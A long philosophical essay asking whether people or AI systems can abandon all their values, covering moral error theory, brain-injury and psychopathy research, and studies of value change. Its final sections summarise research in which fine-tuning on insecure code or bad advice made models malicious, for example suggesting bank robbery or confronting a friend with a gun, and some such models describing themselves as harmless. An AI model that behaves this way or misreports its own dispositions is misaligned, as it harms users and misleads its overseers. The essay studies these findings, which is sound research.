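Richard Garner, a retired professor at Ohio State University, had recommended abolishing morality since the 1990s. In *Morality* (2011), he suggests doing it gradually. People can begin by noticing when they judge that someone is evil or deserves to suffer. Then they can try keeping the thought to themselves, and finally learn to replace it with another, such as that they may be biased. Garner expects this to be about as hard as cutting down on swearing, and much easier than losing an accent. He thinks people will still have habits, preferences,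 policies and aims, which can take the place of moral beliefs, and that people can still tell others what they want from them and why.

Neither man gave up all his values. Marks still judged what people did by his concern for animals. Garner complains that moralists have made people less happy, and he repeats another philosopher's charge that moral beliefs help the rich exploit the poor. Only someone who cares about happiness and the poor would count these as objections to morality. Like Sextus's sceptic, both men stopped believing that their values were correct but kept judging by them.

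Marks admits that little changed. Mockingbird's *The Immoral Ethics of Desire (on the Other Side of Should)* quotes him as finding fewer practical differences between moralism and amoralism than might have been expected. In *Desirism*, he acknowledges that he is still "excessively moralistic" and that even his amoralism can turn into moral condemnation of people who moralise. He had hoped his emotions would follow his conclusions, but they mostly hadn't. He also doubts whether desirism would work better than morality in practice. He ends by recommending reason and compassion, and in *Beyond Amorality* (2023) he says he recommends compassion only because he happens to favour it.

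This is one man's account of himself, and he thinks his personality is peculiar, but it suggests that a person can reject morality as a theory much faster than he can stop feeling that people have behaved badly. If that is generally true, Ann may be wrong about what she achieved on the day of her resolution. She could sincerely announce that she no longer valued honesty and find out the next morning, when her friend asked her to lie, that she still valued it.

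### Giving up every "ought"

Marks still thinks he should see a dentist if he wants to get rid of a toothache. Error theorists usually accept this kind of "ought", because it depends on what a person wants. Garner says that banning words like "good" and "ought" would be useless, since they have so many nonmoral uses. He objects only to using them for rules or values that are supposed to exist independently of anyone's desires and decisions.

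The "ought" that applies to beliefs is a harder case. In *An Amoral Manifesto (Part II)*, Marks writes that if it is rational to believe that morality does not exist, people should believe it for that reason alone. He explains that this "should" belongs to standards of knowledge, not morality. But he concedes that it may also depend on desire, because some people care more about happiness than truth, and he addresses the argument only to people who want the truth. He therefore gave up morality for the sake of truth, much as Nietzsche did.

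An error theory about morality is therefore much less drastic than one about every kind of reason. According to Dines, Bart Streumer defends the more drastic theory. Streumer accepts that nobody can believe it. To believe it, a person would have to think there was a reason to believe it, and the theory denies that there are any reasons.

In *Beyond Amorality*, Marks rejects objective beauty, humour, self-interest, rationality and even truth. He then asks people to stop treating their attitudes as objective, reflect on them logically and keep whichever ones survive. People need some standard to tell which attitudes survive, so he still relies on logic and evidence. He may merely like logic and evidence, as he would say, but he uses them to judge everything else he likes.

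Ann faces the same difficulty if she wants to give up every "ought" along with her values. If she also drops her belief that people shouldn't live by things they have taken on trust, she no longer has any reason to think her resolution was a good idea.

### Whether rejecting morality is a moral position

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It" (1996) that nobody can reject morality without taking a moral position. He reasoned that anyone who says that no action is wrong has to accept that abortion is not wrong, which is one of the positions people defend when they argue about abortion. An error theorist therefore takes the permissive side in that argument and needs moral reasons for his view, just as everyone else does. If Dworkin is right, a person who tries to give up all moral judgements ends up making a very large number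 of them.

The usual reply is that "not wrong" can mean two things. It can imply that an act is permissible, just as a doctor who tells a patient that a mole is not dangerous implies that she has examined it and that it is safe. But a person can also deny that a thing has some property because he thinks nothing has it. Someone who says that Tuesday is not an unlucky day for people born under Leo may think astrology is nonsense. In the same way, Marks dislikes experimenting on live animals but denies that it is wrong. He adds that he doesn't think it is right or even permissible, because those are moral notions too.

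Dworkin could answer that this makes no difference to the person who has to act. If a scientist asks whether he may operate on a live dog, the answer "morality is a myth" leaves him as free to go ahead as "yes, you may" does. But Marks hasn't given him permission, since permission usually gives other people a reason not to interfere, and Marks will still campaign against him.

The reply is convincing, but it works only for error theorists who only deny moral claims. Garner also advises outsiders to leave decisions about abortion and euthanasia to the people directly involved. That advice doesn't follow from the claim that nothing is right or wrong, since an amoralist who hated abortion could campaign to ban it, just as Marks campaigns for animals. Garner's advice depends on a preference for letting people decide for themselves, which many of his readers would call a moral view.

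### Keeping moral talk

Most error theorists don't want to abolish morality. Joyce thinks people might do better to treat it as a useful fiction. He gives the example of a man who wants to get fit and tells himself he must do fifty sit-ups every day. The man knows that forty-nine would do him just as much good, but if he lets himself think about that, he will soon be doing none. Similarly, a clerk may resist temptation better if she tells herself that stealing is wrong than if she works out each time whether it would pay. If a philosopher pressed her, she would admit that stealing isn't really wrong.

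The philosopher Jonas Olson recommends that error theorists keep believing in morality in everyday life and remember their theory only when doing philosophy. Abolitionists object that both proposals encourage people to deceive themselves or one another. *Nonassertive Moral Abolitionism* advises error theorists to give up morality without urging anyone else to.

Joyce's proposal could help someone who has stopped believing in morality, but only if they still have some values. The man doing sit-ups already wants to be fit, and the clerk presumably wants to keep her job and get on with her colleagues. Ann could pretend that honesty is a duty or that cruelty is one, but she would need to care about something to prefer the first.

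Dines makes the stronger objection that people can't do without an ethical point of view at all. In its simplest form, his argument runs:

1. If error theory is true of all morality, there is something illegitimate about adopting an ethical point of view.
2. There is nothing illegitimate about adopting one.
3. So error theory is not true of all morality.

Dines supports the second premise by arguing that ethical thought is indispensable in practice. He says his argument does not establish moral realism, and he allows that particular moral ideas may still be mistaken. A utilitarian, for example, may reject the idea of moral rights.

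An error theorist can answer that needing a belief doesn't make it true. Dines tries to avoid this problem by using "ethical" more broadly than "moral". That makes his second premise easier to accept but his first harder, because an abolitionist can say that he has an ethical point of view too. Marks, for example, calls desirism an ethics. The example of the two abolitionists still supports the more modest claim that people who give up morality need some way to decide how to live, which both of them found among the values they already had.

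### Brain injury in adulthood

Some people with brain injuries keep their moral beliefs but lose much of the feeling that went with them. This can happen after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain that people need for emotions such as compassion, shame and guilt.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six patients whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged in adulthood with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people. The six patients generally had normal intelligence, but their relatives and clinicians said they badly lacked empathy and embarrassment, and that most lacked guilt. All the participants read 50 short scenarios and answered a yes-or-no question about what they would do in each.

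| Type of scenario | Number | Example | Patients compared with the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not moral | 18 | | No significant difference |
| Impersonal | 11 | Turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one | No significant difference |
| Personal, easy | 8 | Abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it | No difference: every patient refused |
| Personal, difficult | 13 | Smothering one's own baby to save a number of people | Odds of saying yes about five times as high |

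Koenigs and colleagues concluded that the patients had not lost the general capacity for moral judgement. They suggested that the patients still knew the rules they had learned, including not to harm others and that it is better to save more lives. These rules gave the usual answer in the easy cases but conflicted in the difficult ones, where the patients lacked the horror that makes most people hesitate to smother a baby.

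Lewis denied that feelings can settle conflicts between values, but the study suggests that they often do in practice. It doesn't show that feelings settle these conflicts correctly, and Lewis could say that both the patients and the healthy participants were following whichever consideration struck them more strongly.

The wording of the question is a weakness. Patients were asked whether they would do something to achieve a particular result, so a patient who said yes may have been predicting his own behaviour without judging that it would be right. The patients also still had some emotions. In an earlier experiment, patients with this kind of damage turned down unfair offers of money unusually often, apparently because they were angry.

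The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that such patients are counterexamples to motivation internalism, because they sincerely judge that actions are wrong without being moved to avoid them. If she is right, Ann could go on making moral judgements that no longer motivated her. Internalists can use Hare's reply and say that the patients are only repeating what other people call wrong. Koenigs's experiment can't settle this, because participants only had to press a button.

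Later research qualifies these findings. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, confirms that these patients usually judge normally unless the case involves seriously injuring somebody with their own hands, but adds that they pay too little attention to intentions. They may be lenient towards a man who tries to poison his friend and fails, because no harm was done. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* notes that in some studies, people with brain injuries were no more willing than other people to sacrifice one person to save several, but gave less mature reasons for their answers.

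Damage to a different area can have the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, were less willing than other people to harm one person to save several. Brain damage can therefore change people's moral judgements, but the patients in these studies still made such judgements.

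### Brain injury in infancy

All six of Koenigs's patients had grown up with normal brains and learned their values before they were injured. In 1999 neurologists at the University of Iowa described two young adults whose injuries came before they could have learned much. One, a woman of 20, had been run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old. The other, a man of 23, had surgery to remove a brain tumour when he was three months old. Both came from stable homes with educated parents, and their brothers and sisters behaved normally.

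Both patients did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but they stole, lied, attacked people and showed no remorse. Patients injured as adults rarely behave this badly. In one test of moral reasoning, the researchers asked the two whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, and why. They mostly gave reasons about avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. Patients injured as adults usually do much better on such tests, because they can still use what they learned before their injury.

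This fits the suggestion that a child can learn values only if something already matters to her. The woman hardly responded to punishment from the age of three, so too little may have mattered to her for her parents to teach her values. But neither patient was indifferent to everything. The man liked television, music and sweet food, and was content to spend his days on them. He plainly wanted things, though it is less clear that he cared about any of them in Frankfurt's sense. The researchers instead proposed that the injuries had damaged the patients' ability to learn from reward and punishment.

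These are only two cases, and the injuries were not in exactly the same place. Anderson and Tranel (2009) described seven people with early damage to the front of the brain. Five had lasting social problems of this kind, one had them as part of a wider mental impairment, and one had no significant problems. An early injury therefore makes it harder to acquire ordinary values but does not always prevent it. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, a review published in 2020, also reports that earlier injuries tend to do more harm to social and moral reasoning.

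These patients never had the values Ann gave up. They are closer to a person with weak unlearned dispositions, and their cases suggest that such a person would find it hard to learn to make moral judgements. Ann's prospects are better if her unlearned dispositions are intact.

### Offenders with psychopathic traits

People with psychopathy also lie, exploit others and feel little remorse, but their brains usually look normal in a scan, according to a neurologist quoted in the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral*. For years many psychologists thought these people did not understand what made an action morally wrong. The evidence came from a test in which people must distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones. Hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the school allowed it, whereas coming to school in pyjamas is wrong only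 because a rule forbids it. In early studies, offenders with psychopathy tended to treat both kinds of act as equally serious.

A prisoner who wants to impress a psychologist might say that everything on the list is terribly wrong. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, therefore gave 109 imprisoned offenders a forced-choice version. The researchers told them how many of the acts were moral wrongs, so nobody could do well by condemning them all. The main result, as reported by Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012), was that an offender's total psychopathy score had no relation to how well he did.

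Cima and colleagues (2010) had similarly concluded that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but don't care, after giving moral dilemmas to offenders with psychopathy, other offenders and healthy people. However, a 2018 analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, which combined many experiments, found that people with more psychopathic traits gave somewhat unusual moral answers, though the relation was small.

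An offender could pass Aharoni's test by knowing which acts count as wrong without judging them to be wrong, just as a visitor to a foreign country can learn which gestures are insulting there without being insulted by them. This knowledge may be enough for a moral judgement on Foot's view, but not on Hare's. The results therefore count against the meaning version of the argument, because they suggest that people can understand "wrong" without caring much about what it applies to, but they are weaker evidence against the motivation version. They also don't show that people can understand the word without ever having learned any values, since these offenders grew up among people who taught them what it meant.

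### Measured changes in values

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach thought that people all have much the same small set of values and differ mainly in how they rank them. In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), he described a survey that asked people to rank the values in each of two lists of 18. One list contained goals such as freedom, equality and a comfortable life, and the other personal qualities such as honesty and obedience.

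Rokeach also tried to change how people ranked the goals. In experiments at Michigan State University, he had students rank them and then told them that students there had, on average, put freedom first and equality eleventh. He suggested that they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that supporters of civil rights ranked equality higher. A control group ranked the goals without hearing any of this. The students who heard it tended to move equality up their lists, and the difference was still there more than a year later.

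The students may have guessed what Rokeach wanted. Some months later, though, the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, invited them and the control group to join, and more of them joined than of the control group. The invitation didn't mention the experiment, so this result is better evidence that their values had changed.

Rokeach thought that the students changed because they were dissatisfied with themselves. A student who considers himself fair doesn't like to learn that he has put equality below a comfortable life. This is internal criticism, and it leads him to reorder his values. Rokeach did not give the students a new value, since equality was already on their lists and they presumably attached some importance to it.

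His method could hardly have found any change in values except a change in their order. Suppose Ruth had taken the survey at twenty and again at sixty. "Obedient" and "broadminded" are both on the list of qualities, so her change from obedience to tolerance would have appeared as a change in their order, even if she had cared nothing for tolerance at twenty and nothing for obedience at sixty. If she had taken up a value that wasn't on either list, the survey would not have recorded it.

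Anat Bardi and colleagues studied value change without trying to cause it. In "The Structure of Intraindividual Value Change" (2009), they reported four studies, done in different countries and over different periods, in which they questioned the same people more than once. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. For example, helping one's friends is close to caring about all of humanity and far from wanting power over people.

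Bardi and colleagues found that when one value became more important to someone, neighbouring values tended to become slightly more important too, and opposite values less important. Values also changed most in the people whose lives had changed most. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if people adjust their values to fit together, as Ruth did. But it doesn't show that they judged each change by their other values, because a new job or a baby could alter several related values at once without anybody reflecting on them.

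In questionnaires based on Schwartz's theory, people rate values instead of ranking them, so in principle somebody could give every value a low score. The questionnaires still can't detect a value that isn't on the list. They would also be bad at detecting someone like Ann. Researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from her answers, to allow for people who rate everything highly. If all Ann's values had faded equally, the subtraction would hide it. Schwartz also recommends leaving out anyone who gives the same answer to most of the questions, on the assumption that she wasn't paying attention. If Ann truthfully answered that nothing on the list mattered to her, researchers would probably discard her answers.

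## 2024 to 2026: Whether training can replace an AI system's values

Rokeach gave his students information about themselves and left them to reorder their values. The developers of an AI system can intervene more directly, by adjusting the numbers inside it until it behaves as they want. Suppose somebody could do this to Ann overnight, so that she woke up caring about tidiness, obedience and national glory instead of honesty, loyalty and kindness. As with a captor's indoctrination, she would not have to justify the change, because somebody else supplied the standard for it. The justification and choice versions of the argument therefore don't show that a trainer couldn't replace every value a system has.

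It is less clear whether the system could make moral judgements while its trainer was changing it or afterwards. Nobody knows whether an AI system treats anything as worth pursuing for its own sake, so claims about its values are easier to test if "values" is defined more modestly, as its stable dispositions to choose some actions over others and to evaluate actions in particular ways.

Behaviour is imperfect evidence for these dispositions, because researchers see only what a system does in the situations they test. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that AI models closely matched people's moral ratings of 30 familiar scenarios, but matched them less well when small changes in wording altered the meaning. For example, people rated campaigning for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than campaigning for the release of wrongfully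 convicted ones, but the models rated the two about equally. This suggests that the models had been responding partly to wording rather than meaning. Bad conduct can also mislead researchers. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that whether a model refuses a request does not always match whether it internally represents the request as harmful.

### Learning what people call wrong

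A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns in two main stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the word that came next more probable. People wrote most of this text, and it is full of praise, blame and moral argument. Learning what people call cruel helps the model predict, for example, how a reviewer will describe a villain. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it does things like answer questions politely and refuse to help with crimes.

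Models seem to acquire moral concepts during pretraining, the first stage of training. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that researchers can detect moral content in a model's internal activity early in this stage. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the moral distinctions models form during pretraining resemble the ones people make when they label texts by hand.

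*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the parts of 14 models that affect how they complete sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". Changing these parts can move a model's answer towards "justified" or "wrong". The search found them in every model, including versions not fine-tuned to follow instructions. They may not be specific to morality, since a model could also use them to assess a rude remark or a risky shortcut.

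A system with neither learned values nor unlearned dispositions can acquire moral concepts, at least in the sense of learning to apply "wrong" as people do. Before pretraining, a model's parameters are random and nothing matters to it, so it seems to start with less than a baby, who has some unlearned dispositions. It can still learn, because training changes its parameters whether or not anything matters to it.

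This weakens the claim that such a system would have no basis for learning to judge, but doesn't refute it, because applying the word correctly may not be enough for a moral judgement. Foot's theory is easier for a model to satisfy than Hare's, which also requires the speaker to be ready to act on what it says.

### Bad advice about cars

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment". Misalignment usually means behaviour that conflicts with what an AI system's developers intended, and they called it emergent because nobody had trained the model to be malicious in general.

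*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives an example from another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. After training on secure code, the model completed a sentence with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it completed the same sentence with advice to track the friend down and confront them with a gun. The comparison with secure code matters because any fine-tuning can make a model's behaviour somewhat worse.

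In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested whether the effect depended on code. For each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave it 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

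Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model misaligned, and training on correct answers did not. When researchers asked a version trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on wrong answers also misaligned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so it did more than undo that refusal training.

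To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. The researchers looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened them to see what changed. One feature with a particularly strong effect was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers, and when they weakened it in the badly trained versions, malicious answers became rarer. Several other influential features related to sarcasm.

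Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice about brakes. Training on such advice therefore strengthens the malicious characters, so the model also shows more of their other habits.

Their explanation fits how easily they reversed the effect. When they fine-tuned the insecure-code model again on secure code, its malicious answers almost disappeared within 200 examples. Training on good health advice worked nearly as well, though it left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. So retraining can remove the general malice without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code, which first produced it.

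### Returning to earlier training

The quick reversal raises the question of how deeply fine-tuning changes a model. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining because they learned it from much more text. The paper supports this with a mathematical result that assumes a particular statistical pattern in the data. Suppose the pretraining text is *k* times as large as the set of examples used to improve the model's behaviour, and someone then trains the model on a little new material. The model's fit to both older sets gets worse, but its fit to the smaller one worsens roughly *k* times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further.

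They also ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although some of the differences were tiny. One pair of errors was 0.159 and 0.202, but another was 0.1719 and 0.1721.

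In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, such as safe answers to users, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. The models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but got worse faster once the bad training began. The decline then slowed, which they take as a sign that the models were nearing their pretrained state. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

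This second experiment is less convincing than the first. The researchers were training the models on bad examples, so a model could have got worse by learning from those examples rather than by returning to its pretraining. The models were also small by current standards, and Ji and colleagues say they did not test the effect over the whole course of training. Even if they are right, a model that returned to its pretraining would not return to one set of values, because it learned to imitate both good and bad people from the same text.

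Later fine-tuning can also leave traces of earlier fine-tuning. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model became malicious through training on insecure code and was then trained on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. It gave almost no malicious answers on the usual tests afterwards, so the bad disposition seemed to be gone. But it still gave some malicious answers when the prompts resembled its training on insecure code.

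### Whether the models can still tell right from wrong

*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes a language model's moral judgement, the ability to match a situation with an appropriate moral label, from its moral motivation, the consistency between the principles it states and what it does. The most direct test of a badly trained model would measure both by asking it which acts on a standard list are wrong, then comparing its labels with those it gave before the training and with its own conduct. Nobody appears to have published this test, but several studies come close.

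*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) suggests that training can change a model's moral judgements themselves. Researchers fine-tuned models to show antisocial traits such as Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people for one's own ends. They gave the models dilemmas in which harming someone would be wrong both by ordinary moral rules and by its consequences. The fine-tuned models endorsed the harm 44.3% of the time, against 22.3% for models without the training. If endorsing an action means judging it right, the training made their moral judgements considerably worse, though they still rejected the harm more often than not.

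In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, and then retrained them on correct versions. At each stage they scored the most harmful of ten answers to each test question. They also asked the models to choose between harmful and harmless courses of action, and to say whether they themselves were harmful or harmless. The table gives average scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

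| Measure | After wrong trivia | After retraining | After insecure code | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful of ten answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Choice of harmful actions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Description of itself as harmful | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Before this training, the models never chose the harmful action. The trivia models came to choose it most of the time and to describe themselves as harmful, so they could still apply the word "harmful" correctly. After retraining, their choices and self-descriptions were nearly harmless again, but their worst answers had improved much less, mainly in the two smaller models. The largest model's score for its worst answers fell from 0.80 to 0.18.

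A model's description of itself can also be wrong. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad material, then asked each resulting version whether it was more like a well-behaved or a badly behaved AI system. The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports chose the badly behaved one at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the well-behaved one every time, although they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to between 65% and 97% of the test questions.

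The researchers also showed each version one of its own answers beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The financial version picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code version picked its own very harmful answers only 14% of the time, but its mild ones 97% of the time. It may have rejected the very harmful answers because it judged them bad, or it may just have learned that descriptions of AI assistants usually say they are helpful.

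Weckauff and colleagues also had the models rate how harmful various answers were. All the badly trained versions rated very harmful answers too leniently and harmless ones too severely. Their standards may have changed, or they may have been unsure and guessed near the middle of the scale, which would produce the same two errors.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that models that had lost much of their ability to produce harmful answers could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous. A model's ability to evaluate harm can therefore be partly independent of its tendency to cause it.

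### New values or the same concepts

These results could mean that bad training replaced the models' values, or that the models kept the moral concepts they had learned and used them for the opposite purpose.

The malicious answers suggest that the concepts survived. The model proposed robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, all of which are crimes. If it could no longer tell crimes from honest work, it would presumably have mixed bank robbery with dog walking. The training need not damage a model's general knowledge either. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that models, including those that had become misaligned, kept their scores on a broad test of knowledge to within about one point. That test doesn't measure moral judgement, but the result makes it less likely that the models were simply broken.

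But someone can change their values and keep their concepts, as a locksmith who turns to burglary still knows how locks work. If a model can identify which of two actions is harmful and now regularly chooses the harmful one, its values have changed under the modest definition, but its concept of harm has not. So the second reading is probably right about the concepts, and the first is probably partly right about the values.

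It is only partly right because the new dispositions are often unstable. The same model may give a malicious answer on one attempt and a kind one on the next, and brief retraining can remove most of the malice. The badly trained models don't share a single set of opposite values either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen sets of bad training data, and finds that models with the same overall rate of misbehaviour can misbehave in different ways.

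A third possibility is that the model's most stable disposition is to continue in whatever character its training and the conversation suggest. An actor keeps his own values when he plays a murderer, and if a model is similar, the bad training changed its role but may not have changed its values. A model, though, may have no values apart from those of the characters it plays. In that case, the toxic persona is as good a candidate for its values as the helpful assistant was.

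None of these models had dropped all its learned values when researchers tested it. The models learned the villain from human writing, just as they learned the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning also works by small adjustments, so it resembles Ruth's change over forty years more than Ann's in one morning, except that the model need not approve of each step. The experiments support the claim that a trainer can change a system's values even when the system has no reason to change them. They don't show a system judging without values, because the training always strengthens one learned disposition as it weakens another.

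### Altering a mind and creating one

If a trainer can replace a system's values, there is still the question of whether doing so is ethical. In his essay replying to Lewis, Carlsmith imagined a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. A bystander can divert it towards another button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and would be glad to exist. Carlsmith thought that diverting the boulder does Alice no wrong, because she never exists. He thought it would be very different to break into her house while she slept and alter her brain to make her love joy, because she would already have values, including not wanting this to happen.

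Carlsmith also denied that choosing Bob's values for him makes him a slave. Bob can think as long as he likes about what to do, and he will choose joy because he loves it. Everyone's values have causes, and Carlsmith thought Bob was just as free when one of those causes was another person's decision.

Developers sometimes say that they are creating a new agent, Bob, rather than altering an existing one, Alice. Carlsmith doubted that this describes current training. Developers adjust a system's parameters many times, and before they finish, it may already have values that it would not want them to change. If it can also be wronged, which nobody knows, further training could be ethically similar to brainwashing. The distinction is hard to apply because there may be no single moment when a random network becomes an Alice.

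Carlsmith thinks it matters whether the person consents, understands what she is agreeing to, and is free to refuse. He also thinks the method matters. He is happy for other people to present him with thought experiments that might change his moral views, but not for them to change those views by adjusting his neurons. He thinks adjusting his neurons this way would be wrong even if moral realism were true and the new values were correct.

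If Alice did consent, she would be using her present values to judge the change, as Ruth did at each step. If she had no values, her consent would be arbitrary, though the change would also have no values to override.

Carlsmith allowed exceptions for self-defence. He thought it would be permissible to shoot a Nazi with a dart containing a drug that makes him permanently kind, if that were the only way to stop him from shooting five children, since it would be permissible to kill him. But he did not think that disliking someone's values is enough to justify changing them. It would be wrong, in his view, to use the dart on a woman whose strange values lead her to peacefully stack boxes of paperclips in her garden. He applied the same distinction to AI systems that might have moral standing, arguing that it is easier to defend making them respect the basic rules that let people live together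 than making them resemble us in every way.

### A starting point in human ethics

In January 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, published *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because human text plays such a large part in its training. The document uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" for this reason, and because Anthropic thinks that encouraging some human-like qualities may be desirable. It does not propose that Claude discard what it learned from human writing and start again, which the young Yudkowsky hoped a machine could do.

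By "good values", Anthropic means genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi reads this as a form of virtue ethics and approves of it. The approach resembles Hursthouse's view that people can only improve an ethical outlook they already have.

Anthropic also has a practical reason for preferring judgement to rules. It believes that training Claude in even a narrow habit often has broad effects, as the experiments with insecure code and bad advice also suggest. Anthropic gives the example that if Claude were trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this did the person no good, it might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping the person.

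The trainer still supplies the standard. Anthropic calls Claude's constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, and Rozenshtein (2026) observes in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that the constitution also makes Anthropic's official decision-making the final authority. Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical values, because training is imperfect and could give Claude bad values without either of them noticing.

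Anthropic also tries to explain its reasons, and hopes that Claude will understand them and ideally agree. That would be closer to moral teaching than to the dart, since Anthropic is inviting Claude to assess the document by values it already has. But Anthropic uses the same document to train Claude, so Claude's agreement would be weak evidence that the document is right. Parents have a similar problem when a daughter they raised to value honesty says they were right to. Her agreement would be stronger evidence if she could also say where they had gone wrong. Anthropic expects parts of the document to look mistaken later, perhaps deeply so, and intends to keep revising it.
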